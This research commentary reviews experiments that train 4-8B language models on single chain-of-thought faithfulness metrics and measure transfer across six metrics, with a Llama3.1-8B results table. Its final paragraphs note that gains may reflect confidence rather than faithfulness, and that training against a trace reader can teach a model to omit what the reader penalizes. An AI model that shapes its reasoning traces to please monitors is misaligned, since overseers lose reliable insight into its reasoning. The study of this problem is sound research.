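Faithfulness metrics can become targets too. If they all measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve the rest. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, includes an experiment that tests this. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, had first published it as a separate paper. It works as follows:

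1. Sample several traces for each question and score them with one faithfulness metric.
2. Train the model to imitate the best-scoring trace, or to prefer it to the worst-scoring one.
3. Measure how the trained model does on the other metrics.

The researchers used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two multiple-choice benchmarks and six metrics. Four are the tests by Lanham and colleagues, scored by how much changing the trace lowers the probability of the original answer. The fifth compares the words in the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the trace. The sixth is the forgetting test, which the researchers call parametric because it changes the model's parameters.

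Training on one of the four trace-altering tests improved results on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA. Here are the scores of Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA. Higher is better except for paraphrasing, where the ideal is 0 because rewording the trace shouldn't change the answer.

| Trained on | Early answering | Added mistake | Filler tokens | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
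| No test | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Added mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Filler tokens | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on added mistakes nearly doubled the score on that test but worsened the paraphrasing score, as it did in 8 of 12 cases across models and benchmarks. Sun and colleagues suggest that the mistakes test rewards sensitivity to changes in the trace, while the paraphrasing test rewards stability. Training on filler tokens improved the early answering score more than training on early answering did. Many of these differences are small, so the exact order may not mean much.

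Sun and colleagues recommend the parametric metric as a training target because its benefits carry over more consistently. The counts hardly support this, because the success rates are nearly equal. Training on the parametric metric improved the other metrics in 47 of 55 cases (85%), after the researchers excluded one poorly performing setup from the LogiQA results. Training on the trace-altering tests improved the parametric metric in 40 of 48 cases (83%). The stronger argument is that the benefit of training on the trace-altering tests varied a lot. On LogiQA, training on filler tokens achieved about 79% of the gain from training on the parametric metric, while training on early answering achieved only 23%.

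Even shared gains don't prove the models became more faithful. Three of the tests measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, so a model that becomes more confident after reading its own trace can improve on all three. Accuracy on OpenBookQA also rose in every setup, which suggests the training changed more than faithfulness. More generally, training a model against any reader of its trace can make the trace less informative, because the model may learn to write what the reader rewards and omit what it penalizes.

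The parametric metric is also harder to apply to mathematics and code, because making a model forget a number or a plus sign may disrupt unrelated calculations, whereas removing a word such as "photosynthesis" affects a fairly specific piece of knowledge. Sun and colleagues therefore tested only multiple-choice questions about science and logic, so their results don't show which faithfulness metric to trust for the long mathematical traces that reasoning models produce.
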